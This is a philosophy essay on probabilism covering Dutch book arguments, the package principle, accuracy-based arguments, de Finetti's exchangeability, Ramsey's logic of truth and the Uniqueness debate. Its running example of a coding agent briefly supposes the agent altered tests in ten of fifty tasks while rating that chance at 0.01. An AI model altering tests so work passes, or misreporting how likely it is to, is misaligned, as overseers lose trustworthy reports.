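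Howson long agreed with de Finetti about the lottery. He changed his mind in *Beyond finite additivity*, published after his death, because of an example by the mathematician Lester Dubins. A number is about to appear on a screen, either from the fair infinite lottery or from a biased source that produces 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. Someone has credence one half in each source. Every number has probability 0 under the lottery and positive probability under the biased source, so whichever number appears, conditionalization will make her certain of the biased source. She knows this before she looks, but her credence in the biased source is still one half.

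De Finetti replied that results of this kind are "called paradoxical only until we become accustomed to them". In 2014 Howson blamed conditionalization instead. In the later paper he calls that response a "strategy of despair" and argues that the credences are inconsistent.

Instead of bets, his argument uses a rule he calls C-minus: if each proposition in an infinite list has credence 1, so does the proposition that they are all true. He argues that certainty should pass from premises to whatever follows from them. In first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", the three laws already ensure this, because anything that follows from infinitely many premises follows from finitely many of them. But probability theory constantly uses infinite conjunctions, and logicians have well-developed systems for those too.

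In the fair lottery, each of the propositions "1 loses", "2 loses" and so on has credence 1, so by C-minus "every ticket loses" also has credence 1, which contradicts the certainty that some ticket wins. In Dubins's example, each proposition of the form "if the number is n, it comes from the biased source" has credence 1, so by C-minus the agent should already be certain of the biased source. C-minus is weaker than countable additivity, and Howson leaves open whether to adopt the stronger axiom. Bartha, in *Countable additivity and the de Finetti lottery*, would give up countable additivity for the fair lottery but sees no serious threat to its use in most applications.

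Some writers try to keep the lottery fair by giving each ticket an infinitesimal credence, a positive number smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. Howson cites Alexander Pruss's objection that Dubins's problem then returns in almost the same form, because the agent's credence in the biased source still rises to within an infinitesimal of 1.

C-minus applies only to lists that we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a line has too many points for such a list. If a dart lands somewhere on a line and each point has credence 0, the thrower is certain of each point that the dart will miss it, although it must hit one. Extending C-minus to this case would rule out all continuous distributions, and with them much of mathematical probability. Howson replies that people measure positions only to within an interval, and that no interval divides into more intervals than we can list. His reason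 comes from the practice of measurement. Deductive logic has no such limit, since any collection of true propositions, however large, is true together. Howson's rule brings credence closer to logic, but its limit depends on what probability theory needs.

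## Does a guaranteed loss show a fault in the beliefs?

Skyrms, Christensen and Howson all assume that bets that are fair separately are fair together. Critics of the betting argument attack that assumption and several others. Pettigrew (2018) divides the argument into three premises in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*. The first links credence to price: someone with credence 0.6 in a proposition ought to pay anything below 0.6 for a bet that pays 1 if it is true. The second is the Dutch book theorem, which nobody disputes. The third is that credences are irrational if they require a person to make choices that leave her worse off in every world than other available choices would. Someone could accept all three and still conclude only that incoherent people are bad gamblers, so the argument also needs a step from bad choices to bad beliefs.

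### Nobody has to bet

A person with incoherent credences loses nothing unless somebody offers her bets that together guarantee a loss and she takes them. Alan Hájek, in his survey of Dutch book arguments, compares her to a traveller. Only people who go to Venice face the possibility of a painful death there, but this is hardly a reason to avoid Venice. Most people rightly believe that no cunning bettor lives nearby, and if one turned up, they could see what he was doing and refuse his bets.

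Some defenders respond by not letting the agent refuse bets. In Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's version, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the agent must post her prices, and an opponent then chooses the stakes and which side she takes. Even so, the opponent may miss the set of bets that guarantees her a loss if finding it takes difficult logic, or he may choose the sides so that she wins. If he is competent and wants her money, she has a reason to post coherent prices, but she may not have a reason to hold matching credences. Suppose she must price a bet on a formula that she knows is either a logical truth or a contradiction, but she can't tell which. A price of 0.5 exposes her to a sure loss, while a price of 0 or 1 gives her some chance of losing nothing. She may prefer to post 0 or 1 even though a credence of 0.5 fits her evidence better.

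Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, replies that such objections "attack the drama, but not the situation it illustrates". He thinks the flaw is valuing the same thing in two ways at once, which he calls divided-mind inconsistency, and that the opposing bettor only exploits it. A large enough reward might make it sensible to be inconsistent in this way, but it would not remove the inconsistency. He also considers the complaint that placing several bets takes time, during which the agent might change her mind. He replies that stating two contradictory beliefs also takes time, and nobody concludes from this that people never contradict themselves.

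Bets in money raise a different problem, because the prices a person will pay can reflect her needs as well as her credences. Someone who needs one more pound for the bus home may reasonably pay an unusually high price for a chance of winning it. Bets in units of value would avoid this, but the usual way of defining those units is Ramsey's, and his axioms about preference already yield coherent credences. Hájek remarks that this threatens to make the Dutch book argument unnecessary. Christensen instead applies his argument to a simple agent, who cares only about money and values every pound equally. If this agent's credences are faulty, so are those of an ordinary person with the same credences, since it would be odd if also caring about catching a bus made them sound.

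Christensen illustrated the remaining worry, that a loss is a harm and not an error, by imagining a Thought Police that tortured everyone whose credences broke the laws of probability. Incoherence would then be very unwise, but the torture wouldn't show that incoherent credences were mistaken. The comparison is imperfect, because the police could just as easily torture people for being coherent, whereas no finite set of bets at coherent prices loses in every world. The betting loss follows from the agent's prices by arithmetic, so it shows something about how those prices fit together.

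The practical objections therefore defeat the argument only if it is read literally, as a claim that people should be coherent to protect their savings. Defenders who give up that reading must identify the fault the loss reveals and show that it lies in the credences.

### Two bets and the sum of their values

The package principle, which Frederic Schick criticised in 1986, holds that a set of bets is worth the sum of what each bet is worth alone. The Dutch Book argument for the addition law depends on this principle, but the arguments for the law about logical truths and the ban on negative credences don't, because a single bet is enough to exploit anyone who breaks either of them.

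The coding agent has credences of 0.6 in Pass, 0.2 in Fail and 0.7 in "Pass or Fail". If it buys bets on Pass and on Fail and sells a bet on "Pass or Fail", it loses 0.1 in every world. The proof assumes that the agent is willing to make all three trades together, and the only reason given is that it would make each trade by itself.

Suppose the agent has just bought the bet on Pass for 0.6, and the bettor now offers the bet on Fail for 0.2. The agent could answer that the two bets together pay exactly what a bet on "Pass or Fail" pays, which is worth 0.7 to it, so having spent 0.6, it will pay only 0.1 for the second bet. If it then sells the bet on "Pass or Fail" for 0.7, it breaks even. *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* makes the general point that it is unclear why an agent that cares about the net outcome of all its transactions ought to make all three.

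In ordinary life, the value of several bets together often differs from the sum of their separate values. Someone who needs £2 for the bus and has no other money may have little use for a bet that pays £1, but two such bets could get her home. Placing one bet may also change the chance of winning another. In Hájek's example, he is confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates his betting on politics, so a bet on Labour makes her good mood less likely.

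Defenders would like to set such cases aside. Hájek objects that the theorem would then be false, because a person's only incoherent credences might be about propositions for which the bets always interfere with one another. Christensen's simple agent answers the part of this objection about money, because it values its millionth pound as much as its first. To answer the other part, a defender could ask which prices the same credences would justify if placing bets had no side effects. That seems fair, because the side effects have nothing to do with whether the credences fit together.

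However, the coding agent that offers only 0.1 for the second bet can value money linearly, believe that its purchases affect nothing, and still deny that the pair is worth 0.8. Winnings add up, but the package principle is about the value of uncertain winnings. It is very close to the addition law, which follows from it at once if equal payoffs have equal value. Patrick Maher made this objection to Christensen. The principle fails in some of the cases where credences break the addition law, so a defender can't use that law to support it.

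Christensen answers with the example of a simple agent who has credence 1/3 in a proposition and 1/3 in its negation. If the agent sold a bet on each at those prices, it would take in 2/3 and pay out 1. He thinks that even people agnostic about the addition law would see that these prices don't fit together, and would take this as a sign that the credences don't either. The package principle would then have some independent intuitive support.

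Not everyone with those credences would accept the prices. A woman with hardly any evidence about the proposition might be willing to buy either bet for 1/3 but sell neither for less than 2/3. Nobody can guarantee a profit from her on these terms, since she would pay 2/3 to buy both bets or receive 4/3 for selling both. She rejects the assumption that each proposition has a single fair price, but she doesn't need to reject the package principle.

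An agent that accepts single prices but rejects the package principle is in a weaker position. The coding agent will pay 0.6 for the bet on Pass if the bettor offers it first, but only 0.5 if it has already bought the bet on Fail for 0.2. The chance of Pass and the value of a pound are the same in both cases, so the difference in price comes only from the order of the offers. This looks much like the dependence on presentation that Ramsey called absurd. It is a good reason to accept the package principle for a few small bets, though an opponent could consistently tolerate the dependence.

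The principle is much less plausible for infinite sets. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve will have to leave the Garden if she eats infinitely many pieces, but not if she eats any finite number. She most wants to stay, and then to eat as much as she can. For each piece, she does better to eat it whatever she decides about the others, but if she eats them all, she has to leave. Their example supports de Finetti's refusal to treat a loss over infinitely many bets on the fair lottery as a sign of a fault in the beliefs.

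### A set of bets that always wins

A woman with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain regards those numbers as fair prices for bets that pay 1. If she buys both bets, she loses 0.10 whether or not it rains. But she is just as willing to sell at these prices, and if she sells both bets, she takes in 1.10, pays out 1 and gains 0.10 either way. Reversing any Dutch book produces a set of bets that guarantees a gain, which Hájek calls a Czech book. If a person's credences are coherent, no set of bets at her fair prices guarantees a gain, for the same reason that none guarantees a loss.

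In *Arguments For - Or Against - Probabilism?*, Hájek constructs a mirror image of the usual argument. Its conclusion is that rationality requires people to be incoherent, because incoherent credences, and only those, allow a certain gain. This conclusion is absurd, but he argues that the argument for it is exactly as strong as the original. Anyone who thinks that the possibility of a sure loss counts against incoherent credences has to explain why the possibility of a sure gain doesn't count in their favor.

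The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Hájek also found a way to break the symmetry. People should accept bets at their fair price and also on better terms, which means buying for less or selling for more. Coherent people can then be certain to win too. For example, the woman above might have a neighbour whose credences are 0.55 in rain and 0.45 in no rain. If somebody offers to buy bets from them at 0.6 on rain and 0.5 on no rain, they will each sell both bets and gain 0.10 whatever the weather. If somebody offers to sell them the bets at those prices, the woman, whose credences are incoherent, will buy both and lose 0.10, while her neighbour will refuse both.

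The result is general. The proof that coherent credences are safe still works when favourable bets are included, because the weighted average of their payoffs across the worlds is above zero. Incoherent credences still allow a Dutch book, because fair bets remain acceptable. Anyone can therefore accept bets that guarantee a gain, but only someone with incoherent credences would accept bets that guarantee a loss. Including favourable bets thus answers the parallel argument that incoherence is an advantage because it allows sure gains. It doesn't show that an incoherent person will do worse in practice, since that depends on who offers the bets.

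Armendt and Skyrms might say that neither the loss nor the gain matters, since both illustrate the same problem, a person giving one thing two different values. Hájek isn't convinced that this is a logical fault. It may be more like the inconsistency of a golfer who plays well one week and badly the next, which has nothing to do with logic. Armendt requires the two values to be values of the same thing. A bet on "Pass or Fail" has the same payoffs as a pair of bets, one on Pass and one on Fail, but the descriptions differ, and someone might not have noticed that the payoffs match. Hájek suggests that such a person has overlooked something, by failing to be logically omniscient, but hasn't contradicted herself.

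Someone who rejects the package principle can also deny that she has valued the same thing twice, because she has valued each of the three bets separately but has never valued the pair together. Susan Vineberg has also questioned the account of the law that logical truths have credence 1. A person with credence 0.9 in "it will rain or it will not" values a bet on it at 0.9, and she gives that bet a second value only if she recognises that it is certain to pay 1.

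Armendt could reply that the objects of choice are payoffs, not sentences, and that an ideal reasoner would see when payoffs are equal. This is reasonable as an ideal, but it makes the charge of inconsistency depend on the package principle and on considerable logical insight. A Dutch book illustrates an inconsistency for people who already accept the principle and the demand for such insight, but it gives others little reason to accept either.

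### Choosing by expected value

Brian Hedden (2013) and Leszek Wroński and Michał Godziszewski (2017) objected to the link between credence and price. Under decision theory's general rule, a person should multiply the value of each possible outcome of an act by her credence that the act will lead to it, add up the results, and choose the act with the highest total. Hedden thinks this rule also applies to people with incoherent credences. Its recommendations match the prices in the Dutch book argument when credences are coherent, but may differ when they aren't.

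Pettigrew illustrates the difference with Cináed, who has credence 0.6 that it will rain and 0.2 that it won't. Somebody offers him £65 for a bet on which he must pay out £100 if it rains. His credence makes £60 the fair price, so the Dutch book argument requires him to sell. But he would lose £35 if it rained and gain £65 if it didn't, so selling has an expected value of 0.6 × (−35) + 0.2 × 65 = −8. Refusing has an expected value of 0, so by the general rule he must refuse. He breaks even at £75 for a bet on rain and £25 for a bet on no rain. These prices add up to £100, and nobody can exploit them.

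This escape works only if the agent's credences in a proposition and its negation don't sum to 1. Suppose the coding agent has credences of 0.6 in Pass, 0.2 in Fail and 0.7 in "Pass or Fail", and credences of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.3 in their negations. Its break-even prices then equal its credences. If the bettor improves each price by 0.01 in the agent's favour, an agent that follows the general rule and considers the offers one at a time accepts all three, and it loses 0.07 in every world.

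Pettigrew's first answer is to permit either rule, since each has some intuitive support in different cases. Someone with credence 0.99 in a proposition and 0.99 in its negation would be foolish to pay £98 for a bet that pays £100 if the proposition is true, since she is just as confident of losing £98 as of winning £2. The general rule does better in this case, because it limits her to £50. It does worse with Dima and Esther, who both have credence 0 that it will stay dry. Dima has credence 0.01 in rain and Esther has 0.99. The general rule gives no weight to the possibility of losing, so under it both women should pay £99 for a bet that pays £100 if it rains. Dima could surely refuse because she thinks rain is very unlikely. If incoherent people may follow either rule, their credences at least permit them to accept a Dutch book. Pettigrew thinks it is irrational to have credences that permit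 a sure loss, even if they don't require one.

The general rule can also require incompatible choices. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Cináed has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, but he also has credences in four finer possibilities: 0.2 in each of rain with wind and rain without it, and 0.3 in each of the two dry ones. He must buy one of two £4 bets, one that pays £10 if it rains and one that pays £10 if it doesn't. On the first pair of credences, the bet on rain has an expected net value of £2 and the other £0. On the four finer credences, these values are reversed, so the rule requires him to choose each bet over the other. The rule can't be right as it stands, so Pettigrew suggests that it only permits these choices. Hedden keeps the requirement and faults the credences instead, so his objection to the Dutch book argument doesn't defend incoherence.

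Pettigrew's second answer accepts the general rule and does without Dutch books. Hedden had described an agent whose credences are incoherent but who never accepts a Dutch book if she follows that rule. There are three worlds. She has credence 0.7 in world 1 and 0 in "world 2 or world 3", but also 0.8 in "world 1 or world 2" and 0 in world 3. Pettigrew offers her a choice between these options:

| Option | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
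|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 77 | 77 |
| B | 74 | 74 | 75 |

Option A is better than option B in every world, but she chooses B. The value of A depends on whether world 1 is actual, so she calculates it as 0.7 × 78 + 0 × 77, or 54.6. The value of B depends on whether world 3 is actual, and she calculates it as 0.8 × 74 + 0 × 75, or 59.2. Her choice is bad for the same reason that accepting a Dutch book was bad, which is that the alternative was better in every world.

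She goes wrong because the credences she uses for A total 0.7 and those she uses for B total 0.8, so B's outcomes get more weight. Pettigrew proves that an agent who follows the general rule always prefers the better option in cases like this exactly when her credences are probabilities multiplied by a constant greater than 0 and at most 1. Such a constant scales all her expected values equally, so their order stays the same. Cináed's original credences of 0.6 and 0.2 could be of this kind, since they are 0.75 and 0.25 multiplied by 0.8. In that case, his credence in every logical truth would be 0.8.

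Pettigrew returns to Dima's case to exclude constants below 1. The case suggested that someone's credence in a proposition does set their price for a bet on it if their credence in its negation is 0. Someone with credence 0.8 in a logical truth and 0 in its negation meets this condition, so he should sell for £80 a bet that is certain to cost him £100. With this addition, every departure from the laws of probability leads to a choice that is worse in every world than some alternative.

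Pettigrew's second argument has one important advantage over the Dutch book argument. Each case involves a single choice, so it doesn't need the package principle. But its general rule still adds up weighted outcomes across exclusive alternatives, so someone who doubts that credences in exclusive alternatives should add may also doubt the rule. The argument also still judges credences by the choices they lead to, so it doesn't apply to Christensen's being with beliefs but no preferences.

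### Error in place of money

Credences also represent the world more or less accurately. De Finetti showed that a penalty for inaccuracy can replace bets in the argument for coherence. Pettigrew credits Roger Rosenkrantz (1981) and James Joyce (1998) with turning this idea into an argument about belief itself. They argue that for any incoherent set of credences, there is another set that is closer to the truth in every world.

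The usual measure squares each credence's distance from 1 or 0, whichever is the truth, and adds up the squares. The woman with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain compares as follows with her coherent neighbour:

| Credences in rain and no rain | Error if it rains | Error if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41 | 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |

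Her neighbour's credences are more accurate by 0.005 in both worlds. The woman can work this out without a weather forecast and without anyone betting. The geometry is the same as in the proof of the Dutch book theorem, where (0.55, 0.45) was the nearest coherent point to (0.6, 0.5). Moving straight to that point brings her closer to both ends of the line of coherent pairs. By Pythagoras's theorem, her squared error in each world falls by the square of the distance she moves, which is 0.05² + 0.05², or 0.005.

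Like the Dutch book argument, this argument needs a converse, which is that no other set of credences is more accurate in every world than a coherent set. The converse holds for squared error. If a person's credence in a proposition is p, her expected squared error for a credence of x is p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x², which is smallest when x equals p. Calculated from her coherent credences, the expected error of any other set is therefore higher than that of her own. A set that was more accurate in every world would have a lower expected error, so no such set exists.

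These results depend on how one measures error. If we add the plain distances instead of their squares, the woman and her neighbour both have an error of 0.9 if it rains and 1.1 if it stays dry. No coherent pair does better than hers in both worlds. With three possibilities, incoherent credences can even have a smaller error than coherent ones. Suppose somebody is about to draw a ball from an urn holding equal numbers of red, white and black balls. Credences of 1/3 in each colour have a total error of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3, or 4/3, whichever ball comes out. Credences of 0 in all three have a total error of only 1. With squared error, the totals are 2/3 and 1, so the coherent credences do better.

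A good reason to reject plain distance is that, by this measure, someone with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain would expect to be most accurate by moving to 1 and 0, although she has learned nothing. A strictly proper measure avoids this problem because, by definition, anyone with coherent credences expects them to be more accurate than any others. Joel Predd and colleagues showed in 2009 that the accuracy argument works for every continuous, strictly proper measure that adds up the errors on separate propositions, so it doesn't depend on squaring.

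A critic can still ask why the measure of error should be strictly proper. One reason comes from the urn example. Credences of 1/3 are clearly reasonable when someone knows that the three colours are equally common, and a measure that ranks them below three zeros in every world isn't measuring what people mean by accuracy. Similar cases can support many other coherent credences without assuming that every incoherent set is irrational. It would be circular to argue instead that coherent credences are rational and so shouldn't undermine themselves.

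Adding up the errors is also an assumption, and like the package principle, it treats a whole as the sum of its parts. But the package principle describes how an agent must value combinations of bets, and an incoherent agent may refuse to value them that way. The sum of errors is a proposed standard for judging her from outside, so she can't escape it by changing her prices, though she can dispute it. She might argue, for instance, that a large error on an important proposition should count for more. Giving propositions different fixed positive weights would change the nearest coherent credences, but some coherent set would still be more accurate than hers in every world.

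The existence of more accurate credences doesn't show that the woman should adopt them. The coherent pairs that are more accurate than hers whether or not it rains all have a credence in rain between about 0.547 and 0.552. But if she knows that the chance of rain is exactly one half, she ought to move to 0.5 for rain and 0.5 for no rain, which would increase her error from 0.41 to 0.5 if it rained.

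## Is coherence enough, or must credences fit the evidence?

A woman who knows that the chance of rain is one half ought to have a credence of 0.5 in rain, but the laws of probability don't require it. Credences of 0.55 in rain and 0.45 in no rain also obey them. De Finetti held that any coherent credences are permissible and that how a person should respond to evidence depends only on her earlier credences. Keynes held that a body of evidence supports a conclusion to at most one degree. A rational credence must equal that degree if it has a numerical value; otherwise, no exact credence is right. Both men reject incoherent credences and differ only over how many coherent ones are rational.

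### Certain of a 150 per cent rise

Suppose a man is certain, on no evidence, that every share price will rise by exactly 150 per cent tomorrow. He gives credence 1 to every proposition that is true in the world he expects and 0 to every other. These credences put all the weight on a single world, so they obey the laws of probability and allow no Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) use a forecast of this kind in *Dutch Books for Language Models* to show that coherent credences can be inaccurate.

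Banning credences of 0 and 1 hardly helps. The man could lower his credence to 0.999 and hold the same credence about each later day, treating the days as independent. If he updates by conditionalization, as most Bayesians recommend, his credences stay coherent, but after a hundred days without such a rise, his credence in one the next day is still 0.999.

Almost anybody would call him unreasonable because he has no grounds for his confidence, and he would be just as unreasonable if a freak rally proved him right. Coherence doesn't require him to have any grounds.

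De Finetti allowed such opinions. He tried to explain why people who start with different opinions usually end up with similar ones after seeing the same results, and his explanation depends on exchangeability.

### Exchangeable trials

A person's credences about a series of trials are exchangeable if they depend on how many trials succeed and not on the order of the successes. Suppose Ann will watch the coding agent attempt a long series of tasks. Her credences are exchangeable if she has the same credence in pass-pass-fail, pass-fail-pass and fail-pass-pass, and treats longer series the same way. She needn't think the tasks are independent. If she did, a hundred passes would not change her credence that the agent will pass the next task.

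De Finetti's representation theorem is about series that could go on without end. If Ann's credences about such a series are exchangeable, they are the same as those of somebody who thinks that the agent passes each task independently with a fixed chance θ, doesn't know θ, and spreads her credence over its possible values. Her credence in any particular order of k passes and n − k failures is the average of

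θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where each value of θ counts in proportion to her credence in it. Only one way of spreading her credence over θ fits.

De Finetti held that objective probability does not exist. If probability is only somebody's credence, it is hard to see what an unknown probability could be, and he used this theorem to reinterpret talk of unknown probabilities. A user who speaks of the agent's unknown pass rate has exchangeable credences about its tasks, and she doesn't have to believe in an objective chance as well.

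People with exchangeable credences also generally learn from evidence. Ann's credence that the agent will pass the first task is the average of θ, and her credence that it will pass the first two is the average of θ². Once it has passed the first, her credence that it will pass the second is the average of θ² divided by the average of θ. The average of θ² is never smaller than the square of the average of θ, so a pass can't make her less confident of another. It makes her more confident unless she began with all her credence on a single value of θ. If she spreads her credence evenly over θ, the averages are 1/2 and 1/3, and one pass raises her credence in the next from 1/2 to 2/3.

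The theorem can fail for a series that must end. Suppose somebody draws both balls, one after the other, from an urn that holds one white and one black. White-black and black-white should each get a credence of one half, so the order makes no difference, but white on the first draw rules out white on the second. No mixture of independent trials reproduces these credences, because giving white-white a credence of 0 requires certainty that θ is 0, while giving black-black a credence of 0 requires certainty that θ is 1.

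### Different starting points, the same hundred tasks

Ann spreads her credence evenly over all pass rates, which statisticians write as Beta(1,1). Ben also has exchangeable credences, but he favours high pass rates and starts from Beta(10,1). Someone who starts from Beta(a,b) and sees s passes in n tasks has a credence in the next pass of

(s + a) / (n + a + b).

Before the first task, this gives Ann a credence of 1/2 (0.50) and Ben 10/11 (0.91). After the agent passes 80 of 100 tasks, Ann moves to 81/102 (0.79) and Ben to 90/111 (0.81). The gap between them shrinks from 0.41 to less than 0.02.

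Ben starts with the same credences Ann would have had after watching nine passes in a row. Those nine imagined passes make little difference beside a hundred real tasks. Neither needed to perceive a logical relation between the record and the next task, because each conditionalized their existing credences on the record.

Cara, by contrast, is sure that the pass rate is either 2/3 or 9/10, and she gives each a credence of one half.

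| Credence in the next pass | Before any task | After 80 passes in 100 | After 8,000 passes in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.500 | 0.794 | 0.800 |
| Ben | 0.909 | 0.811 | 0.800 |
| Cara | 0.783 | 0.779 | 0.667 |

Cara starts closest to the observed rate of 0.8 but finishes furthest from it. A record of 80 per cent is slightly more likely if the pass rate is 2/3 than if it is 9/10, so after ten thousand tasks she is nearly certain that the rate is 2/3. She can't settle on 0.8 because she gave no credence to any value near it.

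Two people therefore converge as Ann and Ben do only if their starting credences leave every pass rate open and they both see the same results, conditionalize on them, and treat the tasks as exchangeable. The three laws of probability don't require any of these conditions.

Treating tasks as exchangeable is a substantial judgement. Suppose the 80 passes came first and the 20 failures came last. Ann's credence in the next pass is still 0.79, because she treats order as irrelevant, but a sensible user would suspect that something broke after the eightieth task. Whether order is relevant is a question about the evidence, much like the questions of relevance Keynes had to answer before applying the principle of indifference.

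People can even treat different things as exchangeable. Dan uses a predicate like Goodman's "grue": he counts a task as a success if it is one of the first hundred and the agent passes it, or if it comes later and the agent fails it. He spreads his credence evenly over success rates, as Ann does over pass rates, so each starts with credence 0.5 that the agent will pass task 101. If the agent passes the first hundred tasks, that same evidence raises Ann's credence that it will pass the next one to 0.99 and lowers Dan's to 0.01.

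Convergence can also be very slow. The coding agent that altered the tests in ten of its last fifty tasks, but has a credence of only 0.01 that it will do so next time, could have reached that credence by updating correctly. If it started from Beta(1,1049), its credence in Edit was about 0.001 before the log, and updating on the log raised it to 11/1100, exactly 0.01. If it keeps altering the tests in one task out of five, its credence will be only about 0.10 after a thousand more tasks and 0.18 after ten thousand.

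For any finite record and any credence between 0 and 1, some exchangeable prior leads to that credence. De Finetti's theorem explains why people who are open-minded in similar ways come to agree, but it provides no objection to those who aren't. De Finetti could accept this, since he wanted to explain agreement rather than enforce it, but he would then be conceding that the man with the shares breaks no rule.

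### Ramsey's logic of truth

Ramsey did not make the same concession, although many writers group him with de Finetti. Gerrard complains that economists have treated the betting method as the core of Ramsey's contribution and largely ignored his pragmatism. After deriving the laws of probability as a logic of consistency, Ramsey asks in the last part of *Truth and Probability* what else makes a belief reasonable. He calls this subject human logic, or the logic of truth.

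Ramsey thought the highest ideal, having only true opinions and being certain of them, was more suitable for God than for people. People form opinions by habit, so he assesses the habits. In his example, a man sees that a toadstool is yellow and concludes that it is unwholesome. If the man is going to think the same way about every yellow toadstool, Ramsey says his credence should equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. A habit is good if the credence it produces is near the proportion of cases in which it leads to truth, and we praise or blame a particular belief according to the habit that produced it.

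This answer follows from Ramsey's account of belief as readiness to act. Someone with credence 3/4 in a proposition acts as he would if he had to choose one action to repeat four times, with the proposition true in three of them. If three out of four yellow toadstools are unwholesome, acting with credence 3/4 that each one is unwholesome turns out best over many toadstools.

Ramsey's logic of truth provides an objection to the coding agent that coherence alone does not. If the agent alters the tests in a fifth of its tasks, habitually giving this a probability of 0.01 has an average squared error of 0.196, while habitually giving it 0.2 would have an error of 0.16. The man who is certain every morning of a 150 per cent rise has a habit that almost never leads to a true belief.

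Ramsey defends induction in the same way. He argues that expecting observed patterns to continue is reasonable because it mostly leads to true opinions. We can know this only by induction, but he didn't think this circularity was vicious. We also can't check the accuracy of memory without relying on memory, since an experiment is useless to someone who can't remember its result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the essay as containing both a subjective theory of probability and a pragmatic view of induction.

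Gerrard places Ramsey's pragmatism closer to that of the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, for whom a belief had to explain the facts as well as guide action, than to that of William James, who put all the emphasis on usefulness. Ramsey would not have praised the habit of an agent whose answer of 0 wins it the job, even though the habit is rewarding. In a short note of 1929, he applied a similar standard to knowledge, which he took to be belief that is true, certain and obtained by a reliable process.

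So Ramsey did not think that coherence was enough for rationality. He even wrote that human logic is sometimes incompatible with formal logic. The agent that took its credences in Pass and "not Pass" from two different frequencies shows one way this could happen. The habit behind each credence passes Ramsey's test, but the two credences are incoherent together.

Ramsey's test inherits the reference class problem, because a habit described narrowly enough covers a single case, in which it leads to truth either always or never. It also differs from Keynes's standard, because it depends on how many yellow toadstools are actually harmful. In a country where they are harmless, a man with exactly the same evidence and the same habit would do badly by Ramsey's test, and might have no way of finding out. The test is most useful to an outside observer who can check how often the habit has led to truth.

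### One rational credence or several?

Today, defenders of the Uniqueness Thesis hold that evidence fixes a single rational set of credences, and permissivists deny it. Permissivists needn't go as far as de Finetti. Most can agree that the man with the shares is irrational and still think that Ann and Ben both started reasonably. Defenders of Uniqueness needn't believe in Keynes's indefinable relation, and they can agree with him that the one rational attitude is sometimes to have no exact credence.

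Roger White gave the best-known argument for Uniqueness in 2005. Suppose Ann thinks that credences of 0.50 and 0.91 are equally rational given what she and Ben know before the first task. She must then admit that her evidence doesn't favour her own credence over his. She could just as well have taken a pill that gave her one of the two at random, but hardly anyone would keep trusting a credence they knew came from such a pill.

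Permissivists such as Miriam Schoenfield reply that Ann has her own standards for weighing evidence, and that by those standards the pill is a bad idea. The expected squared error, calculated from Ann's credence, is 0.25 for a credence of 0.50 and 0.42 for one of 0.91. Calculated from Ben's, it is 0.08 for his own credence and 0.25 for hers. Each therefore has a reason not to risk the other's opinion. But the man with the shares can say the same, since he expects an error of 0. The reply shows that Ann can keep her credence without undermining herself, which coherence already guaranteed, but not that she was entitled to it in the first place.

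The best case for permissivism is that it is hard to believe only one exact credence is right. After a hundred tasks, Ann's credence is 0.79 and Ben's is 0.81. Uniqueness implies that at least one of them is irrational, but it is hard to say which. Carnap's measures were an attempt to answer such questions, but they left open how quickly credences should change with evidence. Scientists face a similar choice when they decide how much a theory's simplicity should make up for a slightly worse fit with the data, and two scientists can choose differently without either making an obvious mistake.

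A defender of Uniqueness may reply that a question can have an answer nobody knows. That is true, but a standard nobody can apply doesn't help Ann and Ben, and it is open to Ramsey's complaint about relations he couldn't perceive. She could say instead, more plausibly, that the evidence supports only "about 0.8", so Ann and Ben are both too precise. But it is then unclear whether "about 0.8" stops at 0.79 or at 0.75, and the evidence seems no better at fixing the edges of a range than at fixing a point. Permissivists have a boundary problem too. If 0.50 and 0.91 are both acceptable before the first task, permissivists must explain why 0.9999 is not, though they may fairly answer that the limit is vague.

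Real disagreements can't settle whether Uniqueness is true, because people who disagree seldom have the same evidence. Ben's 0.91 would have been right by Ann's own standards if he had watched nine passes that she missed. Years of working with similar software might have the same effect, even if he couldn't list what he learned. The strongest support for Uniqueness would be a rule that gives a credence for any body of evidence, with a reason for each of its choices that doesn't depend on the vocabulary or on liking the results. Keynes and Carnap both looked for such a rule and didn't find one. Their failure doesn't prove permissivism, but it makes some form of it more likely than Uniqueness, at least for differences as small as the one between 0.79 and 0.81. It doesn't make the credence of the man with the shares reasonable, because no serious candidate for the rule would allow it.

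## Reasoners who cannot see every logical consequence

Keynes and Carnap looked for a rule connecting evidence with conclusions that the evidence leaves open. But people are also uncertain about conclusions that their premises settle. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the 87,653rd digit of π as an example. Someone who knows how to calculate π but hasn't worked out this digit might have credence 0.1 in each of the ten possibilities. That seems sensible, yet it is a mistake by both de Finetti's standard and Keynes's.

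The digit follows from the axioms of arithmetic and the definition of π, so it is the same in every world where those hold. Her credence that it is a 7 should therefore be 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. A bettor who has calculated the digit can exploit her either way. If it is a 7, he buys a bet on 7 from her for 0.1 and she loses 0.9 in every world. If it isn't, he sells her the bet and she loses 0.1 in every world. The philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that a bettor needs to know only one logical fact that she doesn't. The accuracy argument is just as strict, since a credence of 1 in the right digit and 0 in the others is closer to the truth than hers in every world.

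Keynes's theory has the same difficulty. Her premises entail what the digit is, so relative to them the claim that it is a 7 is either certain or impossible, whether or not anyone can see which. Knowing that about a tenth of the calculated digits are 7s doesn't help her, because adding a premise can't change what the others entail. Keynes could defend her credence of 0.1 only by relying on his troublesome remark that probability is relative to human powers.

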